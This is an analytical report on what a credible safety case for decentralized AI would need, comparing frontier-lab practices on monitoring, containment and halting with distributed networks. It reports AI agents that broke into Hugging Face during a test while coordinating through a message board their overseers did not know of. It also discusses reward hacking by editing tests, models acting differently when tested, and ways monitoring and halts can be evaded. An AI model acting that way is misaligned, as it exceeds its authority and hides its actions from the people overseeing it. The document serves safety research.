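# What a credible safety case for a decentralized AI architecture would need to show

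## What a safety case is and what decentralized AI means

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Companies that build nuclear plants or run railways write safety cases for their regulators, and researchers and governments have begun to ask the developers of the most capable AI systems for them too. In a decentralized AI architecture, several parties share the system's training, running, knowledge or control, and none of them commands the whole. Some designers of such systems argue that they are less likely to cause a catastrophe than a system that one company runs. To judge whether that argument could become a safety case, a reader needs to know which of these things the parties share.

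### The parts of a safety case

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) trace safety cases to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies used to show that a plant was safe by showing that it followed specific design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules gave developers little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. Safety cases grew out of this criticism. They start from the assumption that a system is unsafe and require the developer to argue that it is safe. A reviewer examines the argument, and a regulator or company board then decides whether to go ahead.

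Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components. The *objectives* define "safe enough". An objective can be a number, such as a probability below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more. It can also be a comparison. Makers of self-driving cars, for example, commonly try to show that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. The *scope* is the set of conditions under which the case holds, including what the system consists of, who can use it, which later changes the case covers and when it expires. The *arguments* break each objective into smaller claims that together imply it. The *evidence* is the observable facts that support those claims, such as test results, mathematical models, expert judgments and records of how an organization works.

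Evidence of this kind rarely proves a claim outright. There may always be a *defeater*, a reason that, if true, would make the claim fail, and much of a reviewer's work is looking for one.

Suppose a hospital wants to show that its operating theaters will keep their electricity. Its objective is that a blackout of more than fifteen seconds should happen less than once in a thousand years. The scope covers the present building, mains failures of up to two days, and generators that staff service every month. The argument is that either of two backup generators can carry the whole load, so the theaters lose power only if the mains fail and neither generator starts. The mains fail about twice a year, and each generator fails to start on one attempt in a hundred. Both should therefore fail together on one attempt in ten thousand, or about once in five thousand years. The evidence is the log of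 monthly test starts, a measurement of the load, and the grid company's record of outages.

Then an inspector notices that both generators draw on the same fuel tank, which is a defeater. All the evidence is still true, but the hospital can multiply the two failure probabilities only if the failures are independent, and dirty fuel would stop both generators at once. If the fuel is bad on one occasion in 200, blackouts will happen about once in a hundred years, ten times as often as the objective allows. The hospital could fix this with a second tank, but not with another year of test logs for each generator.

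Critics say that safety cases give a false sense of assurance because an adequate one is so hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

### What "decentralized" can describe

It is hard to tell who controls a system from where its hardware is. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes the largest cloud companies, which can spread one training run over several distant clusters, from communities that train a model together over the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) makes the same distinction, and explains that a company might spread out a run because it is easier to find ten sites with one gigawatt of power each than one site with 10 gigawatts. The company still owns the whole run and can inspect, change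 or stop all of it. This report is concerned with systems in which different parties share the training, the weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone needs to run it), the running of the model, the reasoning, or the votes and ownership. A system can be decentralized in some of these respects and centralized in others.

The engineering has gone furthest in training. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe Pluralis-8B, a language model of 8.6 billion parameters trained over 40 days on 330 contributor machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. The software splits the model into seven consecutive stages. Each "worker" machine holds only one stage, and separate "trainer" machines carry data between stages and hold no weights, so no outside contributor ever had the whole model. But Pluralis, the company behind the run, operated the single gatekeeper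 that admitted machines. It also saved the checkpoints from which newcomers started, so it could probably have assembled the full model. Only its machines averaged the different copies of each stage, because an unreliable volunteer in that role could have spoiled a round. Avraham and colleagues write that "this run was not decentralized" and that doing without a central orchestrator is still a goal.

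People call possession of a model's weights decentralized both when each party holds only a fragment and when anyone can have the full set. Meta trained LLaMA-2-70B in a conventional central cluster, but the weights are public, so only possession is decentralized. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) compare that model with their own, which strangers trained over the internet and anyone can now download. Participants needed no approval, though each was expected to provide at least eight Nvidia B200 processors. More than 70 independent contributors took part, according to the cryptocurrency news site Unchained. Each participant ran a full copy of the model, but a validator scored the proposed updates and chose which ones entered the model in each round, and the updates travelled through the storage service of one company, Cloudflare.

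Whether a model is split into fragments or released as public copies matters a great deal for safety. The holders of the fragments can stop the model by refusing to cooperate, but once anyone can download a model, its makers can't stop others from running it, even if they vote to withdraw it.

Running a model is separate from both. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. Producing the attempts took up most of the computing. Contributors could do this by running the model on consumer-grade graphics cards, and a cryptographic check let others verify that they had run it properly. The training side then sent new weights to all the contributors through a tree-shaped network, and they ran whatever version they received.

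A designer can also divide the reasoning among several agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes four AI agents producing a financial report. One searches for market news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyze the trends, and the fourth assigns these tasks and writes up the result. The group can do something that no member can do alone, but everything passes through the agent that assigns the tasks. The agents may also be copies of one base model. Tomašev and colleagues consider this an advantage for coordination, since copies are less likely to conflict. To a safety reviewer, it looks more like a shared point of failure, because a flaw in the base model could affect every agent.

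Claims of decentralization are hardest to check from outside when they concern votes and ownership. Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in tokens for AI work. Crowdfund Insider's *Covenant AI Announces Exit from Bittensor Project After Calling it Decentralization “Theatre”* (2026) explains that Bittensor presented its governance as distributed, with a "triumvirate" of three people approving network updates. In April 2026 Covenant AI, the company behind the model, left the network and alleged that the co-founder Jacob Steeves had kept authority over it, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*, Steeves denies cutting off the company's token income, one of the central charges, and says he has no power to do so. Even by Bittensor's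 account, three people approve the updates to a network with open participation.

### Structural arguments and who makes them

A structural property is a feature of how a system is built that is said to make a harm less likely. For example, one could argue that nobody can secretly repurpose a model because nobody holds all of it. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't count as a structural property, because it is a safeguard added to the system.

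Decentralization is attractive because a safeguard lasts only as long as the people in charge want it to. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel points out in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026) that whoever holds a model's weights can train away its safety conditioning, and that the organization that deploys a system decides what it is for, whatever the trainer intended. Companies also change owners and strategies. If a harm required many independent parties to cooperate, the public would not have to trust any one of them.

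Buhl and colleagues say that a safety case must conclude with an outcome ("the system is safe enough"), not a fact about the product, such as its conformity to a design standard. "Nobody holds all of it" is a fact about the product, so the safety case must still show that it is true of the system in operation, that it stays true, and that it prevents the harm in question. Safety also still depends on good conduct, but by any group large enough to act as a single company could, rather than by one company.

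K. Eric Drexler, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made an early and detailed argument of this type in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposes that general AI capability can come from a large collection of services, each with a bounded task, instead of from a single agent with goals of its own. For example, a translation system might know more history and chemistry than any human, but its task is to turn one text into another, and the task ends when the translation is done. Drexler also separates the development of services from their use, so that developers can test a stable product before they release it, and he argues that AI could speed up AI research without any agent that rewrites itself. His model divides the reasoning among services but would allow one company to own them all, and he sees decisive advantages in centralized development that pools experience from many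 deployed systems, as with self-driving cars. He does not call the result safe, and one of his chapters is titled "The AI-services model brings ample risks".

Goertzel, who heads the company SingularityNET, goes further and argues that an open, decentralized network whose reasoning people can inspect is the best available bet against catastrophe, depending on seven conditions he calls hinges. He has in mind Hyperon running on ASI:Chain. Hyperon is a software framework that combines neural networks, probabilistic logic and evolutionary learning around a shared graph of knowledge, the Atomspace. ASI:Chain is a blockchain, a ledger that many machines maintain jointly, meant to let Hyperon systems run on computers around the world with no central owner. In a sequel, *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* (2026), Goertzel describes spreading pieces of the Atomspace over many machines and proposes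 splitting control of the reasoning in the same way.

Much of this is still a plan. The ASI Alliance, which joins SingularityNET with the firms Fetch.ai and CUDOS, released an alpha version of Hyperon and a developers' network for ASI:Chain, promising that "no single company holds the keys". The alliance's forum dates the release to November 13, 2025, and in the 2026 sequel Goertzel still described the chain as something his team was rolling out. The governance design that SingularityNET outlined in an interview with DL News includes time locks, which delay a change before it takes effect, and voting in which token holders delegate their stake. Goertzel writes that decentralization "doesn't, in itself, fully solve anything", that the largest holders can capture a vote weighted by stake, and that nobody has yet solved this problem.

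### The example network

A blockchain at that stage has no settled distribution of votes to calculate with. A hypothetical network with fixed numbers, referred to here as the example network, can stand in for it. One hundred operators run its machines and vote by stake, which means each has votes in proportion to the tokens it has deposited.

| Operators | Votes each | Votes together |
|---|---|---|
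| The largest operator | 15% | 15% |
| The next four | 10% | 40% |
| The other 95 | about 0.47% | 45% |

A change to the system needs more than two-thirds of the votes, and operators with more than one-third can block it. The operators are not all independent of one another. Seventy of them use the same base model, and the largest operator and two of the next four rent their machines from the same cloud company.

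## How frontier laboratories argue for safety today

Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, have published arguments since 2023 that their models are safe enough to run. A reviewer would probably expect the operators of the example network to argue their case at least as well. But the operators could reuse only some of the laboratories' arguments, because most of them rely on one company being able to inspect, change and stop the model.

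### Capability thresholds and risk reports

The laboratories started with frontier safety policies, which explain how a company will keep the risks of its most advanced models acceptable. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares these policies and counts twelve. A typical policy names dangerous capabilities in advance, specifies when the company will test for them, and lists the safeguards the company must have once a model reaches them.

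One example is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, written partly to comply with laws in California and the European Union. It covers severe harms from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Such harms include an incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

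For most of these risks, OpenAI defines three tiers of capability. For cyberattacks, a tier 1 model helps an attacker about as much as public resources would. A tier 2 model removes the bottlenecks that keep a small group from attacking on a large scale. A tier 3 model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

Before OpenAI releases a model, it runs automated tests that approximate these abilities. It treats the scores as a lower bound, since better tools or prompts may later improve the same model's performance. It also draws on human experts and outside evaluators. When it could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold, it has assumed that the model had. Staff then write down why the remaining risk is acceptable and list any "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold",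 which a safety engineer would call defeaters. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on the document, as do external experts "as available and appropriate".

The easiest argument in such a document is that the model is unable to do the harm, but this argument stops working as models improve. Fortune (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. The rating comes from OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which remains in force beside the newer policy. OpenAI can no longer argue that this model is unable to do serious harm in cybersecurity, so it has to show that its safeguards against that risk are good enough.

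Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their frameworks, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage its users' work or their oversight of it. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible. It cited as evidence that tests had found no consistent dangerous goals, that the model was not good enough at complicated sabotage to carry it out unnoticed, and that the company monitored how staff used the model. An internal team and METR each reviewed the report, and METR broadly agreed with the conclusion. Anthropic's scaling policy of February 2026 made risk reports a regular requirement.

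Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels", which resemble OpenAI's tiers. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. In September 2025 it extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research, reasoning that such models can be dangerous before any customer uses them.

### What OpenAI asks for before a training run

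An incident at OpenAI soon showed how much can go wrong before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share AI models. The agents had been working together for months, leaving each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's employees did not know about, Fortune (2026) reported in August. OpenAI said it had always monitored its agents closely, but only in the "highest risk workloads".

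On September 28 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines. The company now believes that nobody should continue a frontier reinforcement-learning run without structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case. But it calls a full safety case "an aspirational north star" and doubts that anyone can yet make the argument as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models behave in new and complex ways at each new level of capability.

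*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the evidence that the documentation should contain. Part of this evidence concerns alignment training, which aims to give a model the goals and conduct its developers intend. People and automated tools review the training data and adjust the graders that score the model's attempts. AI agents look for flawed training tasks and repair them. For example, if a model earns points whenever its program passes a set of tests, and it can edit those tests, it can learn to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. The training team also has to track whether the model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result, since that would make good test results much less informative.

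The documentation must also cover containment. Training and testing take place inside sandboxes, which are computing environments that restrict what a model can reach. OpenAI wants several layers of protection around the sandboxes and the infrastructure beneath them, with red teams (people or models that attack a system to find its weaknesses) continually testing those layers. It also wants tamper-proof records of what every agent did.

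Monitoring supplements this. The monitors should have high recall, meaning they catch nearly every instance of the misbehavior they look for, even if they raise some false alarms. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert by its deadline, the affected training run pauses automatically, so a suspicious run can't continue just because an employee is asleep or distracted.

After the training team has made its case, another team member writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument and estimates the risk separately. In the hospital example, this person would have to find the shared fuel tank before the operating theaters opened. The training team must reply to the report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing every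 affected run at once if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), the leaders responsible for a training run at OpenAI answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. OpenAI also wants to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, because the model may have written training data for other models or graded their work, and its faults could persist in them after the company has withdrawn it. After a serious incident, researchers should look for the cause by changing one part of the training at a time or by regenerating the model's responses. OpenAI should then publish the findings.

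OpenAI is still putting these recommendations into practice, so they show what it intends more than what it has achieved. Everyone with a veto works for the company, and at least one of them may run the department that wants the training to go ahead. But any one of them can stop the run, and everyone knows whose veto it is. In the example network, even the largest operator cannot block a change alone, and blocking a change would not stop something already running. The network also has no manager who could hold an operator responsible in a performance review.

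### Watching and stopping a model

A pause requires a system that can carry it out. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described the company's own, a central system that connects all research jobs in which a model produces output, including training, evaluation and data processing. *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), by the technology desk of the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网科技), explains the sequence.

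1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on how serious a problem looks, it raises an alert or stops the job directly.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
3. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses.

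The whole process takes at most 35 seconds from the order to stop. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay, which occurs because the software temporarily stores recent permissions instead of checking them each time. If Control Room fails, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service returns, so an attacker who disables it also stops the models. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs. The company's public services run on a more centralized system that already has its own way to withdraw a model.

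This figure is impressive, but it covers only the time after someone or something decides to intervene. OpenAI failed to notice the message board for months before the Hugging Face attack, and a faster switch would have made little difference to that. A halt also doesn't undo what an agent has already done on other people's computers, and it works only if every request passes through software that OpenAI controls. If someone ran a copy of the weights on other machines, its requests would not go through Control Room, so the halt would not stop it.

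Monitoring also has limits. Fortune reported in September that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. People cannot read all of that, so models have to do most of the monitoring. In its framework, OpenAI anticipates that this will stop working at some point, and defines tier 3 of loss of control partly by a model's ability to evade human control in ways that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out, even when the monitors read the model's reasoning. Developers who rely on monitoring in a safety case should therefore specify the capability level at which that argument no longer holds.

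Monitoring is also expensive. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes the system that the company introduced for its riskiest work after the attack. A job that costs $100 without monitoring costs about $120 with it. A single company can decide to pay that, but in a network where each operator pays for its own machines, an operator who secretly skipped monitoring would save about a sixth of the bill and gain an advantage over those who kept it.

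OpenAI combines these measures in what it calls defense in depth, and which matters most depends on the model's stage. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) emphasizes sandboxes during research. When staff begin to use a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors its behavior closely. After public release, it adds protection against misuse by customers. A network that anyone can join may not have such stages, since its operators could train a model, use it and offer it to the public at the same time.

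### Reviewers and critics

Most of the people who judge a frontier laboratory's safety arguments work for that laboratory. Anthropic has promised to admit independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise on September 12, 2026. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including the AI safety organization Apollo Research, the interpretability company Goodfire, and METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise because they do not give the assessors the same access as employees.

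Government reviewers also depend on the companies' cooperation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests many frontier models before release, but it has no legal power to demand access. In September 2026 the White House asked the laboratories to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI regained access after 17 days and concludes that the institute can no longer take such access for granted.

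AISI thinks that capabilities have advanced faster than several of the methods for managing risk and overseeing models, and that risks now emerge during development itself. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on October 12, names the technical practices and controls it considers most urgent. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes it as guidance on gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate their models. AISI hopes to work out good practice with developers rather than impose requirements, and this work could later inform formal standards.

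In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in how the United Kingdom regulates AI. The first is that the UK has not defined which harms matter and how much risk is acceptable, and no safety case can have a proper objective without that definition. Several others concern evidence. The government cannot demand access to models, nobody independently verifies safety claims, and developers do not have to report incidents or produce safety evidence before release. The committee also finds gaps in controls on training and internal use, the power to stop a system, liability for harm, and whistleblower protection.

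The remaining gap is the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible release, and it matters particularly for decentralized AI. A project that publishes its weights cannot correct a mistake later, so it needs better evidence beforehand, but it may have less money to gather it.

Feakins and colleagues, safety engineers at the University of York, make a more basic criticism of the laboratories' arguments. They examined the safety cases that AI researchers have proposed since 2024 and found that most try to justify a model after its developers have finished it. The developers test the model and conclude that it is safe to release if they find no unacceptable danger. In established industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design, and keep revising it until they take the system out of service. For example, an aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful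 decisions throughout its development. Tests confirm those decisions, but test flights without a crash would not be enough on their own to justify using the engine.

Feakins and colleagues fear that the result will be "paper safety", in which a document exists mainly to approve a decision already made. They also find claims with evidence attached but no argument connecting the two. For example, one proposed safety case cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but doesn't explain why the evidence is enough. They also point out that AI researchers justify safety cases by citing the method's record in fields such as nuclear power. Researchers can't claim that record as support if they leave out the methods those fields use.

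OpenAI's September guidelines address part of this criticism, since they apply before and during reinforcement learning and call for the company to fix faults in the training itself. But reinforcement learning comes after the developer has chosen the model's design and trained the base model on a large body of text. Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to cover those earlier decisions too.

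Advocates of decentralization have an advantage here, because a structural property is the kind of design decision that safety engineers want to see in a safety case. The difficulty is keeping the case up to date for as long as the system runs. A laboratory can give that task to a department. In the example network, operators may leave, change their software or buy more tokens, and nobody is responsible for checking whether the original argument still holds unless the network appoints someone.

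### Arguments that depend on a single operator

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible safety arguments for an advanced AI system into four categories. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, or that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one. For much more powerful systems, the developer might instead defer to AI advisers that have proved credible. Laboratories now rely mainly on arguments from inability, control and trustworthiness. Control includes containment, monitoring and halting, and a decentralized project would need a different replacement for each.

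Capability tests carry over most easily, because anyone who has a model can run them. But testing one model does not show what a network can do, since a team of agents like the one in the Google DeepMind example might carry out a cyberattack that no member could alone. The tests would have to cover the agents and their tools working together, and someone would have to repeat them as the network grew.

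Evidence of alignment applies only to the model it describes. In the example network, 70 operators use the same base model, so a good study of that model could support claims about all 70. The study would not cover the other 30, and it would no longer apply to any operator who retrained the model. A reviewer would therefore want proof of which weights each operator is running.

Monitoring is harder to divide. If an agent on one operator's machines writes to an agent on another's, each operator may see only its own side of the exchange. OpenAI owned the machines its agents worked on and still missed their message board, and a similar board would be even harder to detect in a network where nobody has all the records. The operators could pool their records, but they would then have to trust whoever reads them, and customers might object to sharing private data.

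| Argument | What a laboratory offers as evidence | Does it depend on a single operator? | What a decentralized system would need in its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the capability | Test results below a danger threshold, with a margin for abilities the tests missed | Only slightly: anyone with the model can test it, but someone must decide what to test and when | Tests of the agents and tools working together, repeated as the network changes |
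| The model cannot get out of its environment | Layers of protection that red teams keep attacking | Yes: one company sets up and secures all the machines | Proof that every operator meets a common standard, or that a few careless operators cannot cause the harm |
| The model is aligned | Reviewed training data, corrected graders and tests of behavior | Partly: one company controls the training, but the result lasts until someone retrains the model | Proof of which weights each operator runs, fresh tests after retraining, and tests of how the agents behave as a group |
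| Someone is watching the model | Monitors with high recall, unalterable records and deadlines for answering alerts | Yes: one company can see all the records and pays for the monitoring | Records that reviewers can examine across operators, named people who must answer alerts, and a way to share the cost |
| Someone can halt the model | A central system that refuses further output within 35 seconds | Yes: every request passes through one company's software | A known halt threshold, a measured time to stop the whole network, and evidence that no working copy runs outside it |

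## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

"Decentralized AI is safer" cannot be the main claim of a safety case, because no observation could show it to be false. If a decentralized network caused a disaster, its supporters could always reply that a company would have caused a worse one. A testable version has to specify the harm, the period, the system boundary, the alternative used for comparison, and the structural property that is supposed to make the decentralized system safer.

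### The harm and the period

A safety case could borrow OpenAI's limit of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, which applies to harm "arising from a single incident". Counting harm by incident is a problem for a decentralized system. Suppose that 70 operators in the example network share a flaw in their base model, and that in one week the flaw causes each of their systems to do $20 million of damage. The total is $1.4 billion, but if each operator's damage counts as a separate incident, each is far below the limit. Decentralization would then look safer only because it divides the damage among more operators. The claim should count all harm from one cause as one incident.

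A probability also needs a time period, because a risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 2% over twenty years. A year is a reasonable choice, since most safety cases expire and need renewal. It is better for the case to cover harm from anything that happens in the network during that year, even if the harm occurs later. Otherwise, it would leave out an attack in March that used models copied from the network the previous November.

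### Where the system ends

Safety engineers begin by drawing a system boundary between what the safety case covers and what it treats as the outside world, as Austin Long, a doctoral student at York, explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026). They usually put the parts that the designer controls inside the boundary. If it is too small, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if it is too large, the designer becomes responsible for things that no designer could influence. Long doubts that anyone yet knows how to apply such methods to very capable AI, because doing so raises unsolved questions from agent foundations, a field that studies what an agent is.

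The problem starts earlier with a decentralized network, because if each operator made a safety case only for the part it controlled, no safety case would cover the network as a whole.

It can be hard to find the right boundary even inside one company. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents used an internal server for software packages as a message board to share discoveries between test runs that were supposed to be independent. Autio (2026), in *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty*, asks what the agent was in this incident: the weights, one running copy, a copy with its memory and tools, or the whole group. A developer who treats each copy as the agent will try to improve the model, while one who treats the group as the agent will also cut the connections between copies. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) adds that interactions between components can create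 a hazard even when no component has failed, and counts the people who oversee the agents as part of the system.

A more useful rule for a network is to include everything the safety argument relies on and everything the network supplies to others. The owner of a chemical plant doesn't control the wind, but the plant's safety case still has to cover a gas leak that the wind could carry into a town.

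By this rule, a fork falls partly inside the boundary. The network cannot control a copy on someone else's machines, but its design affects whether anyone can make the copy and how much the copy could do alone. The safety case has to cover both effects of the design.

Outside agents need similar treatment because Goertzel wants the network to include a marketplace where many agents work together, and some of them may belong to strangers with bad intentions. The safety case can make claims about which requests the network accepts, how much computing an outside agent can buy, and whether that agent can alter knowledge that the others use, but not about the strangers' intentions.

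According to Long, engineers usually assess a system under stated operating conditions and concentrate on its intended use, not on deliberate attacks. The safety case for an open network can't leave attacks out, because an attacker can join the network and buy votes. It should state how many hostile operators it allows for.

### The comparator and the property

Goertzel compares his network with two alternatives: a closed company that doesn't let outsiders inspect its AI, and freely downloadable models that nobody coordinates. These comparisons need separate arguments, because a network could easily do better than one alternative and worse than the other. Its advantage over the company would be that no small group can secretly redirect it, while its advantage over downloadable models would be that nobody can take a working copy and remove its safeguards.

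The comparison also has to hold capability and use constant. A network of weak models is safer than a frontier laboratory because weak models can do less damage, whether or not they are decentralized.

Finally, the property needs a number and a test it could fail, and "nobody controls the network" has neither. For the example network, the author might claim that no ten operators can, on their own, change the models or software the others run. The voting rules support this claim, because a change needs more than two-thirds of the votes and the ten largest operators have about 57%. A reviewer could still refute it by finding ten operators who can make the change without a vote, perhaps because they hold the keys that approve software updates.

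| Choice | Wording for the example network |
|---|---|
| Harm | Insiders turn the network's agents to an attack that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, counting all harm from one cause together |
| Period | Everything that happens in the network during one year, whenever the harm follows |
| System boundary | All 100 operators, their models and shared software, any copy taken from the network, and whatever the network lets outside agents do |
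| Comparator | A closed laboratory that runs equally capable agents for the same amount of work |
| Property | No ten operators can change what the others run unless more operators agree |

Together these choices produce a testable claim: over one year, ten hostile operators are less likely to turn the example network to an attack of this size than ten hostile employees are to do the same at a comparable laboratory, because the hostile operators cannot change what the other operators run. This is much narrower than "decentralized AI is safer". It doesn't cover accidents, for example, and a complete safety case would need further claims for those. An obvious defeater is that the ten operators might be able to carry out the attack with their own machines, in which case their lack of power over the other ninety would not matter.

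### Goertzel's seven conditions

Goertzel makes the claim partly testable. He argues that neither open nor closed development is safer in isolation, and that which is safer depends on seven conditions. Some of these are facts about the world, which a safety case can only assume and support with evidence, while others are properties of the design, which engineers can build and test.

| Condition | The question | Fact or design? |
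|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Will the first AI with human-level general ability need a giant data center that governments can find and watch? | A fact about the world, though Hyperon is meant to change it |
| Observability | Can people tell what a system is doing, whether it has rewritten its own code, and whether someone has copied it? | Design |
| Takeoff | Will AI that improves itself speed up gradually or suddenly? | Mostly a fact about the world |
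| Forkability | Can a person or group run a copy alone, for their own purposes? | Design |
| Lead-scaling | Does the whole network keep pulling ahead of a copy that has broken away? | Both, since the design combines people's contributions but cannot guarantee that size pays |
| Offense and defense | Does an early advantage help attackers or defenders more? | A fact about the world, different for each kind of harm |
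| Stewardship | Do the people in charge want what is good for others, and are they competent? | Both, since voting rules are part of the design but good conduct is not |

Even a perfect design would therefore leave part of the argument open. Goertzel admits three weak points, the most serious being that an attacker may need only a brief lead in one field, while defenders must be good enough at everything to detect and contain the attack. He imagines a group that uses an AI a tenth as intelligent as the network to design a deadly virus. No later response could recall the virus. He replies that secrecy at a closed company would not reliably prevent this either, because of espionage and reverse engineering. This supports his comparison with closed development but does not reduce the danger.

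He also concedes that a rich adversary, such as a state, could rebuild enough of the network's advantages outside it, which would undermine claims about forks. The third weak point he concedes, that large token holders could capture votes, would undermine claims about who can change the system.

### Will advanced AI need giant data centers?

Much of Goertzel's argument depends on whether advanced AI needs giant data centers, which governments can find and limit. If it can run on ordinary, scattered hardware instead, he argues, nobody can enforce a pause, and the only remaining choice is between kinds of decentralized AI.

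On December 4, 2026, Anthropic published evidence for this premise. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many recent gains had come from better algorithms. He also warned that rules that apply only above 10²⁶ operations would miss some capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers.

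Even so, 10²⁶ operations is far more than scattered home computers could manage. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, the training would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days. If the example network divided the work equally, each operator would need 290 chips, and more because slow internet connections would leave the chips idle some of the time. At 10²⁵ operations, each operator would need 29. The strangers who trained Covenant-72B over the internet used roughly 5 × 10²³ operations, about one two-hundredth of 10²⁶.

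Later training can make up some of the difference. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Reinforcement learning can produce gains like these, and it suits a decentralized network fairly well because volunteers can generate the model's attempts separately, as they did for INTELLECT-2.

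However, the word "most" in Anthropic's statement matters. A forum user concluded in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure was bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more.

The final training run is also a small part of the work. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, mostly for research and development (Downing 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). In the third quarter the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A network might be able to repeat a training method that Anthropic had already found, but finding the method may have taken far more compute than using it.

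Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the best-resourced developers, including the AI laboratories within Google and Meta, together use less than half of the world's AI compute. But the chips may still be concentrated at large sites. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

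Advocates of open models can also point out that these models catch up quickly. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that they lagged the best closed models by about three months on average, and the gap is still a matter of months. This is good evidence that capable models soon become available to everyone, but weaker evidence about how people can train them, because developers usually train open models in large clusters before publishing the weights.

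Any particular level of ability does take less computation to reach over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in two years. The saving could be smaller for a network that trains on a modest scale, because many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*).

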